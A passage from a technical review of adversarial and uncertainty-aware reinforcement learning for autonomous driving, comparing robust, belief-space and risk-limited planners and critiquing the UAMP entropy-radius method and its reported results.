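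This caution is the optimal solution to the game as posed, but training can also fail before it finds a solution. If every attempt ends in a crash, the policy cannot learn which attempts were better. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unconstrained minimax training removes the useful gradient signal in this way, and that the policy collapses into overly conservative driving.

A zero-sum opponent can also lower the ego vehicle's reward without causing a crash. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) shows an attacking car that forces the ego vehicle off its line and halts its progress, so the ego vehicle's reward stops growing. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that zero-sum opponents may learn to reduce efficiency or comfort instead of exposing dangerous failures, so they reward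 their opponent only for collisions.

### An opponent that holds back

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried a different change to the opponent's reward. Their ego vehicle had to keep its lane or change lanes on a straight three-lane road with no other vehicles. The opponent disturbed the car's own acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum, and leaving the road counted as a collision. The experiment therefore studies how to train against an opponent but does not test how a policy copes with other drivers.

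With a zero-sum reward, they saw three kinds of failure. Some policies became too cautious. Some never recovered from failing early in training and settled at a low level of performance. And the opponent became predictable, since the largest disturbance was nearly always its best move, so the policy overfitted to that one attack. Their remedy was a *semi-competitive* game, in which the opponent's reward is

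$$r_2=-r_1+r_c$$

where $r_1$ is the policy's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus for keeping each disturbance below its limit. Early on, the policy fails under weak and strong disturbances alike, so the opponent does best with weak ones, which also earn the bonus. As the policy improves, weak disturbances stop working, and a stronger attack becomes worth the lost bonus. The difficulty thus rises roughly in step with the policy's skill.

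They trained policies with each reward in two ways. In the usual alternation, each side trains against the other's latest version. In *fictitious self-play*, each side trains against an average of the other's past behaviour, so that neither adapts only to the opponent's latest strategy. A fifth policy trained with no opponent. Each policy drove 500 runs in every test.

The policy with both changes, the bonus and the averaging, never left the road under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a new opponent trained specifically to beat it. (No failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.) When Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer changed the simulated car's steering response or axle distance, this policy was safer than the ordinary policy, which was trained without an opponent, but earned slightly less reward. The other three adversarial policies generally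 did worse than the ordinary policy on both safety and reward. So adversarial training did not help by itself, and with one network per method, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The same idea applies in traffic when the opponent is a driver with its own trip to complete. Lee and colleagues' learned drivers were opponents of this kind, since even hostile ones earned reward for reaching their destinations. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a policy trained in traffic of varying hostility completed more of its route than the alternatives in every adversarial test set. Policies trained against a fixed style of attack lost more performance when the style changed. Each policy also tended to do best in scenarios from the generator it had trained with, which is a reason to discount results that use the same opponent for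 training and testing.

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on "robust reinforcement learning" for driving addresses tampered observations rather than uncertain driver intent. The opponent slightly alters what the policy sees, such as the measured speed of a nearby car, while the other drivers behave as usual. Fan and colleagues study this problem, as does *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's left-turn simulation, the surrounding cars follow IDM throughout. The paper's policy succeeded in 95.6% of episodes under a mid-strength attack, against 48.2% for the best alternative, but this doesn't show that it could handle a driver who unexpectedly refuses to yield. With no attack, it also drove more slowly, averaging 10.98 m/s, while a standard policy averaged 12.97 m/s and was equally free of collisions.

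### Limiting the opponent to plausible actions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, keep the zero-sum game but let the car's belief decide what the opponent may do. Their main example is a car approaching a person who is crossing the road and who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Each type $k$ has a set $\mathcal{U}_k$ of possible actions. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction only. The opponent may choose any action that fits at least one type the car still considers reasonably likely:

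$$\hat{\mathcal U}(b)=\bigcup_{k:\,b(k)\ge\tau}\mathcal U_k$$

Here $b(k)$ is the car's current probability for type $k$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2. While the probability of a Segway is 0.25, the car must allow for movement of up to 8 m one way and 2 m the other in the next second, a band 10 m wide. Once the probability drops to 0.15, the Segway's actions leave the set, and the band shrinks to 4 m. With $\tau$ at zero, no type ever drops out, so the car always guards against all of them.

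A simpler planner could also drop unlikely types, but it would then plan as if they were gone for good. Hu and colleagues instead make the belief part of the state, so the policy plans for how the belief will change. Let $z$ be the positions, speeds and belief together. The value of $z$ is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(z),\;\max\big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{u^e}\min_{u^o\in\hat{\mathcal U}(b)}V(z')\big\}\Big\}$$

where $g$ is negative once the car has hit the person or left the road, $\ell$ is positive once it has reached its target, $u^e$ and $u^o$ are the two sides' actions, and $z'$ is the state that follows. (The full version also allows for noise.) If $V(z)$ is zero or more, the car can reach its target safely whatever the opponent does within its limits.

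Because the opponent's moves change the car's belief about its type, the opponent can gain by deceiving the car. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements, which kept both types plausible. The car steered left, and the person responded by moving in a way that only a pedestrian could. With the Segway ruled out, the car turned right and passed in front. Steering left helped the car get information about the other party, as edging forward did in the merge.

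### Four policies over 1,000 trials

Hu and colleagues compared their belief-space policy with three others. An *optimistic* policy plans only for the most likely type, a *contingency* policy guards against every type except those below the threshold, and a *robust* policy always guards against every type.

The first comparison used a simplified crossing, small enough to solve numerically without reinforcement learning. Each policy drove the same 1,000 random scenarios. When the opponent stayed within its limits, the optimistic policy failed in 11% of trials and the contingency policy in 3.1%, while the robust and belief-space policies never failed. The average time to finish was 6.27 seconds for the robust car, 4.73 for the belief-space car and 4.49 for the optimistic car. In this version, guarding against everything made the robust car about a second and a half slower than the belief-space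 car but did not stop it from crossing.

In a further test, the opponent could act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, although the belief-space policy assumed a threshold of 0.2. The robust policy still never failed. The belief-space policy failed in 3.3% of trials and the contingency policy in 3.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The belief-space policy therefore lost most of its safety advantage over the simpler contingency policy when its assumption no longer held.

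The fuller version adds nine possible destinations for the person and is too large to solve exactly, so both sides are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A trial times out after 10 seconds. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 trials that had no failure, then the percentage in which the car also reached its target in time.

| Opponent | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Belief-space |
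|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, within the belief's limits | 59.3 / 59.3 | 68.8 / 60.5 | 77.7 / 15.4 | 94.3 / 94.1 |
| Adversarial, limits removed | 37.5 / 37.5 | 48.7 / 46.4 | 91.9 / 15.6 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
| Adversarial, ignores the belief | 94.8 / 94.8 | 98.5 / 97.7 | 92.6 / 18.8 | 99.0 / 98.5 |
| Walks to a destination, with some randomness | 89.7 / 89.7 | 94.0 / 85.5 | 94.8 / 45.5 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

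With the limits removed, the robust policy freezes. It has by far the best safety figure, 91.9%, but it finishes only 15.6% of trials and times out in about three quarters. In one example, the person stood in the middle of the road, the planner found no safe way past, and the car stayed stopped until time ran out. Even when the person is simply walking somewhere, the policy finishes fewer than half of its trials.

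The belief-space policy did much better than the others in the first row, but it had trained against that kind of opponent. The last row is better evidence because no policy's training was designed around that walker, and the belief-space policy had both the fewest failures and the most completions. In the second row, where the opponent could act like types the belief had ruled out, the policy failed in 36.4% of trials, up from 5.7%, so its safety depends on inferring the opponent's type correctly.

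In the robust column, failures fell from 22.3% to 8.1% when the opponent gained more freedom, which should not happen against an opponent that plays optimally. The opponent in those rows is a network trained against the belief-space car, so its attacks may not work as well against other cars. The robust policy is also an approximation, and it failed in 7.4% of trials against the unrestricted kind of opponent it was meant to withstand. Hu and colleagues note that the safety guarantee no longer holds when reinforcement learning approximates the solution.

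All these rates come from encounters with a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Hu and colleagues also tested an encounter with a human-driven car, at one intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic, but they show individual runs and give no rates. A pretrained network predicted up to 64 possible paths for the other car, and the opponent could make that car depart from a predicted path by up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. In some runs the robust car swerved so hard to avoid the other car that it left the road, so over-caution can appear as a violent swerve as well as a stop. All the policies got through the intersection when the other car replayed its recorded path.

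Later work still confines the simulated human to a range inferred from predictions. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024), that range depends on the robot's own plan, so the robot can learn to influence what the human does. Other designs set the width of the range by how uncertain the predictor is.

### Planners that never cross first

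Two newer studies measure the same trade-off in planners rather than trained policies. Each planner solves an optimisation problem while driving, using an explicit forecast of the other vehicle. The results are still relevant because a planner's designer also has to decide which driver behaviours to guard against. They also rule out one possible explanation for freezing in trained policies, a failure to learn how to go, because a planner that never goes is carrying out the solution to the problem its designer set.

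Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, simulated two tractor-trailers approaching an unregulated crossing, each 15 m away and travelling at 20 km/h. Every 0.7 seconds the other driver either brakes or keeps going, with even odds at the start. Seven decisions make a tree of 128 possible futures, and the planner prepares a response to each branch. The robust version must keep a safe distance in every future with nonzero probability. The other versions may ignore unlikely futures as long as the risk stays under 0.05.

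| Planner | Crosses first | "Collisions" | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Total risk limited, cautious approximation | 47.05% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Total risk limited, close approximation | 47.57% | 1.72% | 0.71 |
| Risk limited at each step, close approximation | 49.96% | 4.94% | 0.64 |

Each row averages 10,000 simulations. The cost penalizes harsh control and departures from the desired speed and lane, so lower is better. A "collision" here is any approach closer than the planner's safety margin of about 0.6 m, so some of the counted collisions involved no contact.

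The robust planner never crosses first because there is always a branch in which the other driver keeps going. Ignoring the least likely branches let the truck cross first in 47% of runs, with no collisions. Raising the crossing rate by another 3 points came with a collision rate of nearly 5%. Most of the progress that the robust planner gave up was therefore available at almost no measurable risk.

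How the planner measures risk matters as much as the limit. Suppose a driver has a 50% chance of keeping going at each decision. The chance of keeping going five times in a row is about 3%, which is below the limit, so a planner that measures risk over the whole sequence may ignore that future. A planner that measures risk only from the driver's latest decision never crosses first either, because the 50% chance that the driver keeps going is always too high to ignore.

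These planners knew the true probabilities of the driver's decisions and planned only once. In a second test, a highway lane change, they replanned every 0.3 seconds with probabilities learned from data, and no version collided in 100 runs. The robust planner completed 69 lane changes and timed out in the other 31 runs. The versions with the close approximation completed 77 to 81, but 100 runs are too few to reliably distinguish that difference from chance. For two of the seven planners, the published outcome rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one figure for each must be wrong. Caution seems to reduce progress less when the planner can keep revising its plan as the other driver moves, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure that replanning is the reason.

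### Collision-free runs that went nowhere

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, tested three planners at a four-way intersection without signals. In each of 100 trials, the simulator randomly chose whether the other car would go straight, turn left or turn right. One baseline assumed the other car would keep going straight at constant speed. A *chance-constrained* baseline estimated the other car's intent and left enough distance to keep the risk at or below 1% at each forecast step.

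| Planner | Collision | Reached the goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | 36 | 64 | 0 |
| Chance-constrained | 10 | 58 | 32 |
| Xu and colleagues' pipeline | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The chance-constrained planner avoided collisions in 90% of trials, against 64% for the straight-line planner, but reached its goal in 58%, against 64%. In 32 of its 100 trials, it got stuck without crashing. Xu and colleagues write that 58% of its collision-free trials reached the goal, but in their table the 58 is out of all 100 trials, which makes it 64% of the 90 without a collision. Of the 32 stuck trials, 25 were among the 37 in which the other car turned left. The planner crashed in 6 of those 37 and reached its goal in 6.

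A planner's forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it looks, so the distance the planner must keep from the other vehicle grows until it exceeds the width of the lane. The solver then has no solution, and the car repeats its last workable command. Depending on that command, the car stays where it is or drives into the other vehicle. A trained policy always outputs some action, so it cannot fail in quite this way, but it can still learn to wait whenever the forecast is uncertain.

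Xu and colleagues' pipeline avoids the problem by working out the collision risk first and then giving the planner a box of road that it can always stay inside. It succeeded in all 100 trials, but the car took 1.91 times as long as it would have on an empty road. The straight-line baseline took 1.23 times as long in the trials it completed. The pipeline acts on the most likely intent, much like the optimistic policy in Deception Game. When Xu and colleagues replaced its intent estimate with a random guess, it collided in 29 of 100 trials. The simulated driver picked one manoeuvre and kept to it, so the 100 successes do not show how the pipeline handles a driver who hides or changes an intent. The closest test of that was a single run with small wheeled robots, in which the other robot zigzagged. The intent estimate swung back and forth, and the ego robot held back and then crossed safely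 in 15.3 seconds.

Excessive caution doesn't guarantee safety either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on left turns across oncoming traffic. The system collided in 7 of 273 runs, and the assessment rated 245 of the other 266 as ultra-conservative.

Unlike people, the simulated opponents in these studies also do not learn from repeated encounters with the same cautious car. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn to assert priority every time and the vehicle stalls. They propose that the vehicle occasionally refuse to yield, so that pedestrians face a very small risk of collision or, more often, an uncomfortably close pass. In their trial with a real automated vehicle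 and human participants, a game-theoretic model of such stand-offs fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well and suggested that they were avoiding the loss of personal space as well as a collision. If drivers adapt in the same way, a policy that guards against the worst case would make less progress on a real road than in a simulator whose drivers never change.

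## Widening the margin when the intent forecast is unsure

The robust planner that Börve, Murgovski and Laine tested had to stay clear of every possible move by the other driver, however unlikely. A policy could instead keep a small margin when its forecast of what the other driver will do is fairly certain, and widen it otherwise. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues published Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning (UAMP), a system built on this idea.

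Many earlier reinforcement-learning systems feed predicted intents to the policy as if they were facts. *MAPPO-PIS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one example. Its automated cars in a merging area send each other their planned paths for the next eight steps and predict human drivers' paths with the IDM formula and the lane-change rule MOBIL. If a car's planned path overlaps with another vehicle's path, the car switches to the action that maximizes its smallest gap over those steps. The check considers only one future per driver, so it doesn't account for a human who departs from the formulas.

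### From a forecast to a radius

At each time step, UAMP forecasts what every nearby human driver will do. One neural network summarises the driver's recent motion, and a second combines that summary with those of the surrounding vehicles. The result is a probability $p_v(a)$ that driver $v$ will make manoeuvre $a$, for each of five manoeuvres. UAMP then computes the *entropy* of the forecast, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

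$$H_v=-\sum_a p_v(a)\ln p_v(a)$$

The entropy is 0 if one manoeuvre has all the probability. It is largest, at $\ln 5\approx1.61$, if all five are equally likely.

Next, UAMP adds up the entropies of the neighbours, giving nearer vehicles more weight:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_v w_v H_v$$

A driver who is hard to read therefore matters a lot in the next lane and little at a distance. The total $\varepsilon$ is the radius of an uncertainty set around the forecast $p$, of the same kind as in the merge example at the start of the report:

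$$\mathcal U=\{q:\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\varepsilon\}$$

TV stands for *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, or the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In UAMP, the radius changes from moment to moment with the forecast, instead of being fixed in advance as in the merge example.

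The set affects the policy through its training. UAMP trains with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, estimates the return $V$ from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. Ordinarily, the training target for the critic is the reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next. UAMP replaces that average with the lowest average that any distribution in the set can produce:

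$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal U_t}\mathbb E_q\big[V(o_{t+1})\big]$$

Once trained, the policy no longer computes a worst case. It maps its observations and the forecast probabilities to an action, so any caution in its driving was learned during training.

### One neighbour, worked through

The minimum looks hard to compute because the set contains infinitely many distributions, but a simple formula gives it. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it for sets of this kind:

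$$\min_{q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_q[V]=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb E_p\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\varepsilon\big(\alpha-V_{\min}\big)\Big\}$$

$\alpha$ is a cap on the values. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the probability of the best outcome, the optimal cap is the highest value, and the formula reduces to the plain average minus $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the best and worst values. In this case, the worst distribution moves $\varepsilon$ of probability from the best outcome to the worst.

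Suppose there is one neighbour, with a weight of 1. The forecast probabilities are 0.9 for "keep lane" and 0.1 for "cut in", and the critic values these outcomes at 10 and −50. The plain average is $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$. The entropy of the forecast is $0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303=0.325$. Moving that much probability from "keep lane" to "cut in" leaves 0.575 and 0.425, so the guarded value is $0.575\times10-0.425\times50=-15.5$.

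With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.95, the ordinary target is 3.8 and the guarded target is −14.7. If the critic's current estimate is 0, ordinary training makes the action that led here more likely, while guarded training makes it less likely. With guarded training, the policy gradually learns to keep its distance from drivers whose next move is unclear.

The same radius would change the behaviour of the merging car in the earlier example. At a yielding probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.199, and edging forward is still the best guarded choice, at 6.5 against 4 for waiting. After the other driver holds speed for half a second, the probability falls to 0.83, the entropy rises to 0.46, and the guarded value of edging forward drops to about 4.2, still just above waiting. At a probability of 0.8 the guarded value is 3.8, so this moderate doubt is enough to make the car wait,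 even though edging forward has a plain average of 6.8.

The deduction also applies at every step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general method, the *robust Bellman equation*, in which each state's value already includes the worst case for all later steps. If a car follows a neighbour for a long time, the radius stays at 0.325, and the best and worst outcomes differ in value by only 1 at each step, the deduction is about 0.31 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, these deductions add up to about 6. The calculation is more pessimistic than a single wrong forecast would justify, because the driver can choose the worst manoeuvre anew at each step, while a real driver's intent usually lasts for several seconds.

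### How spread a forecast is and how wrong it is

The set protects the policy if the driver's true probabilities lie inside it. That depends on how far the forecast is from the truth, which entropy doesn't measure because it is calculated from the forecast alone. The table extends the example to other forecasts.

| Forecast (keep lane / cut in) | Radius | Plain average | Guarded value |
|---|---|---|---|
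| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 4.0 | −15.5 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.500 | −2.0 | −32.0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | −20.0 | −50.0 |

Suppose the driver is equally likely to cut in or not, so the true value is −20. If the forecast gives a cut-in a probability of only 0.01, the guarded value is 6. The true probability is 0.49 away from the forecast, almost nine times the radius. If the forecast is correctly 50:50, the guarded value is −50, as though the driver were certain to cut in. The guard is therefore weakest when the forecast is confidently wrong and strongest when the forecast is correctly uncertain, even though the plain average already accounts for that uncertainty.

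Setting the radius to the forecast's entropy guarantees that the set contains the true distribution whenever the driver has already decided on the manoeuvre the forecast ranks most likely. The true distribution then puts all its probability on that manoeuvre, so it is $1-p_{\max}$ away from the forecast, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest forecast probability. The entropy is at least this large, because it is an average of terms $-\ln p(a)$, each of which is at least $-\ln p_{\max}$, and $-\ln x$ is never less than $1-x$. If the driver has decided on a different manoeuvre, the set often leaves the truth out. With only two possible manoeuvres, it excludes a driver who is certain to cut in whenever the forecast gives "keep lane" a probability above about 0.65.

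The radius also has the wrong units. Entropy's units depend on the base of the logarithm, whereas total variation is an amount of probability. With base 2, a common choice, the entropy of the 0.9 to 0.1 forecast is 0.469 and the guarded value is −24.1 rather than −15.5, although the driver is the same.

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so a radius of 1 or more puts every possible distribution in the set. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) accordingly restricts the radius to values below 1. With five manoeuvres, the entropy used to set the radius can exceed 1. If "keep lane" has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other four manoeuvres has 0.075, the entropy is already 1.03. At a radius of 1 or more, the guarded value is the value of the worst manoeuvre, whatever the forecast. UAMP then applies the worst-case rule from the start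 of the report to a driver who will probably keep lane. Cheng and colleagues' printed algorithm has no step that caps the radius, though small distance weights could keep it below 1.

The radius can be too small when there are several neighbours, because a weighted average of their entropies does not grow as errors about separate drivers accumulate. Suppose there are three neighbours, each with the 0.9 to 0.1 forecast, and the weights add up to 1. The radius is still 0.325. But if each forecast is wrong by 0.325 and the drivers act independently, the probability that all three keep lane falls from 0.73 to 0.19. The forecast joint distribution is then wrong by 0.54, so the true distribution lies well outside the set.

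### What the proof assumes

Cheng and colleagues support the design with a bound on the *value bias*, the error in the critic's average that comes from using the forecast $p$ instead of the true distribution $q$:

$$\Big|\mathbb E_p[V]-\mathbb E_q[V]\Big|\le 2\varepsilon\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

The proof first writes the bias as a sum of the differences $p(a)-q(a)$, each multiplied by a value. It then replaces each value with the largest possible one, which leaves the sum of the absolute differences, or twice the total variation distance. Finally, it assumes that distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

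Cheng and colleagues make a harmless error in one step of their proof. They assume that no value is larger in size than $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$, which is false if, for example, all the values lie between −50 and −40. Because the differences $p(a)-q(a)$ add up to zero, subtracting the same constant from all the values first repairs the proof. It also halves the bound, to $\varepsilon(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$. In the worked case, the new bound is $0.325\times60=19.5$, exactly the drop from 4 to −15.5.

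The last step is the weak one. Cheng and colleagues write that the radius "is defined such that" the truth lies within it, but their algorithm defines it as a weighted entropy, without reference to the truth. With the forecast of 0.99 to 0.01 and a true split of 50:50, the bias is 29.4, which exceeds the bound of 6.7. The result is therefore correct for any radius that contains the truth, but it gives no reason to think that entropy produces such a radius.

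### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, such as when a driver has not decided yet. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as when its training data did not include this kind of junction. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unfamiliar objects in camera images, notes that predictive entropy mixes the two. High entropy may mean that an input is unfamiliar, or that it is ambiguous but well represented in the training data. Robustness is mainly needed for epistemic uncertainty, because averaging over the possible outcomes is the right response when their predicted probabilities are accurate.

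A common alternative is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. As *Position* (2026) points out, this measure has a ceiling that depends on the number of networks, and it can't reliably tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even when the two differ greatly. It failed in Haklidir's driving task, where the five networks soon agreed however much information was missing. *Position* recommends also estimating how unusual the input is compared with the training data. For UAMP, that would mean a larger radius when a driver's recent motion looks unlike the training traffic, even if the forecast is confident.

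According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), current motion predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new, complex or interactive ones. An entropy radius based on such a predictor would be too wide in ordinary traffic and too narrow in a contested merge.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) examined a planner designed to keep its collision risk below a limit. The planner violated its safety limits when its uncertainty estimates were too small and froze when they were too large. The study checked the estimates with scoring rules, which compare each predicted probability with what happened. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so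 lower is better. For a driver who cuts in half the time, a forecast of 0.01 has an average Brier score of 0.49, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Entropy ranks the 0.01 forecast ahead because it is more certain.

### Setting the radius from measured errors

The radius could be set by comparing the forecast with what drivers went on to do, instead of from the forecast's own entropy. Suppose that drivers cut in 18% of the time, not 10%, at the moments in a test recording when the forecast gave "keep lane" a probability of 0.9. The measured distance is then 0.08. Using it as the radius in the worked case gives a guarded value of $4-0.08\times60=-0.8$, far less pessimistic than the −15.5 from the entropy-based radius. For a forecast of 0.99, the same check might give a radius well above the 0.056 that entropy gives.

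*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes two ways to correct such errors in the forecast itself. One adjusts the probabilities after training, using data that the network hasn't seen, and the other adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training objective. Both need data from drivers like those the car will meet, because a forecast that is well calibrated on one motorway may not be on another.

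Policies that interact with other drivers also change how those drivers behave, which can invalidate a margin based on past prediction errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem using a car and a pedestrian. It builds on *conformal prediction*, which records how far each pedestrian's actual path departed from the predicted one, then picks a radius that covers, for instance, 95% of those errors. A new pedestrian will stay within that radius of the predicted path with 95% probability, provided that the car doesn't influence how people walk. But a wide radius makes the car hesitate, and the pedestrian responds to that hesitation, which changes the errors. The paper proposes starting with a wide, safe radius, computing a policy, running it, measuring the errors again and repeating.

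UAMP has the same circularity, because a more cautious policy changes how the drivers around it behave. Measured errors, unlike entropy, would show whether the radius still fits after the policy has changed.

### Results by number of lanes

Cheng and colleagues tested UAMP in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Several automated cars share a road with simulated human drivers who follow IDM. The comparison includes one rule-based controller and four reinforcement-learning methods:

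- MVCM, the rule-based controller, follows the car ahead while using data sent by several vehicles further up the road.
- IPPO trains each car's policy on what that car can observe.
- rMAPPO does the same but has a critic that sees the whole scene during training.
- P-DRL adds predictions from a physics-based model of the other drivers.
- MAPPO-PIS is the intent-sharing method of Guo and colleagues.

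Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of time steps the car took to reach its goal.

| Method | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM | 1.00 / 38.4 | 1.00 / 34.7 | 1.00 / 25.5 |
| IPPO | 1.00 / 41.2 | 0.96 / 45.4 | 1.00 / 23.5 |
| rMAPPO | 0.85 / 58.9 | 0.91 / 49.4 | 1.00 / 24.4 |
| P-DRL | 0.94 / 53.3 | 0.98 / 38.2 | 0.98 / 24.2 |
| MAPPO-PIS | 0.91 / 62.5 | 0.96 / 55.2 | 1.00 / 27.8 |
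| UAMP | 1.00 / 38.4 | 1.00 / 31.6 | 1.00 / 21.3 |

UAMP and the rule-based controller both succeeded in every episode. IPPO, which treats its intent predictions as certain, did the same on two lanes and on four. The table therefore shows that UAMP is more reliable than some learned policies, but not that it is safer than a simple rule. UAMP's travel time equals the rule's on two lanes and is 9% shorter on three and 16% shorter on four. Its ride is also more comfortable, as measured by the root mean square of the car's acceleration, where lower is better. On two lanes this is 0.143 for UAMP, 0.243 for IPPO and 0.551 for MVCM.

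Cheng and colleagues' text does not match the table. They write that all methods had a success rate of 1.0 on two lanes, but the table lists 0.85 for rMAPPO, 0.94 for P-DRL and 0.91 for MAPPO-PIS. They also write that UAMP and rMAPPO had the same success rate on three lanes, but the table lists 1.00 and 0.91. The table is probably right, because they also report that UAMP improved on P-DRL by 6.4% and on MAPPO-PIS by 9.9% on two lanes, which matches the table's figures.

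The speed figures are also hard to reconcile with the travel times. On four lanes, UAMP has the shortest travel time, but its average speed of 20.3 is lower than that of four of the other five methods. Speed multiplied by time should roughly equal the length of the road, but it comes to 432 for UAMP and 531 for IPPO. The two measures may cover different cars, because Cheng and colleagues average speed over the automated vehicles but define travel time as the number of steps the ego vehicle needs to reach its goal. Their claim of "comparable or higher average speed across all configurations" doesn't hold on four lanes, where IPPO was 11% faster than UAMP.

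The table has one number per cell and no spread across training runs. Of the 18 travel times, 17 are exact multiples of 0.1, although Cheng and colleagues print them to three decimal places. This would happen if each were the average of ten tests timed in whole numbers, or if the figures had been rounded to one decimal place. If the success rates come from about 100 episodes each, chance could explain P-DRL's two failures on three lanes but not rMAPPO's 15 on two lanes.

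Some of rMAPPO's failures may also have been time-outs rather than collisions, since on two lanes it averaged a speed of 8.0 against 15.2 for UAMP. Collisions in SUMO depend on the settings. SUMO's *Safety* page explains that a program that forces a vehicle into an unsafe speed or lane change can cause a crash only if it also switches off the simulator's own checks. If the checks were on for some kinds of manoeuvre, part of a perfect score is due to the simulator.

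MAPPO-PIS had the longest travel time on all three roads, possibly because Cheng and colleagues tested it in a different simulator. Guo and colleagues developed it in a simulator where human drivers follow IDM and MOBIL, the same rules it uses to predict them. SUMO has its own default lane-change model, so the predictions would be less accurate there unless Cheng and colleagues replaced that model.

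The most direct evidence for the guard comes from removing parts of UAMP. Without the intent forecast, the cars were slower. With the forecast but an ordinary training target, they were faster, but fewer reached their goal and the ride was rougher. With both the forecast and the guard, they kept most of the extra speed and the success rate fell only slightly. This supports the view that a policy that treats forecasts as certain drives too aggressively. It doesn't show that entropy is the right way to set the radius, because neither variant keeps the guard with a constant radius. A constant such as 0.3 might work as well.

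### Aggressive drivers who differ by a metre

In a second test on three lanes, Cheng and colleagues varied the mix of driving styles. "Cautious" traffic has 60% cautious drivers and 10% aggressive ones, "aggressive" traffic has 10% cautious drivers and 60% aggressive ones, and "medium" traffic has 20% of each. The remaining drivers are normal. The table gives travel time, then the acceleration measure.

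| Traffic | MVCM | rMAPPO | UAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14.6 / 0.90 | 12.9 / 0.82 | 11.4 / 0.16 |
| Medium | 14.8 / 0.89 | 14.7 / 0.79 | 14.0 / 0.45 |
| Aggressive | 19.5 / 1.04 | 18.2 / 0.76 | 20.9 / 0.17 |

UAMP was the fastest of the three in cautious traffic and the slowest in aggressive traffic, where it took 15% longer than rMAPPO. It was much smoother throughout. This would make sense if aggressive drivers are harder to forecast, so that the radius grows and the policy drives more cautiously. But Cheng and colleagues do not report success rates by driving style, so we cannot tell whether the slower driving prevented any collisions. A policy that simply stayed behind slow traffic would also score well on smoothness.

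The driver styles differ less than their names suggest, varying only in minimum gap (1.6 m for aggressive drivers, 2.0 m for normal ones and 2.6 m for cautious ones) and in sigma, a driver-imperfection setting of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.25. Sigma is supposed to produce the irregular driving mentioned at the start of the report. But SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* lists sigma for three car-following models, and IDM isn't one of them.

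A SUMO user had noticed the problem years earlier, when IDM cars with sigma set to 0.5 behaved identically every time. Jakob Erdmann confirmed on the mailing list that SUMO's IDM is deterministic (*Is imperfection (sigma) supported by IDM ?*, 2020). The current source code, *MSCFModel_IDM.cpp*, uses the minimum gap and has no sigma term. Users can add randomness with a related model, EIDM (*ACC car following model and randomness*, 2024), or with a separate device that distorts what a driver perceives.

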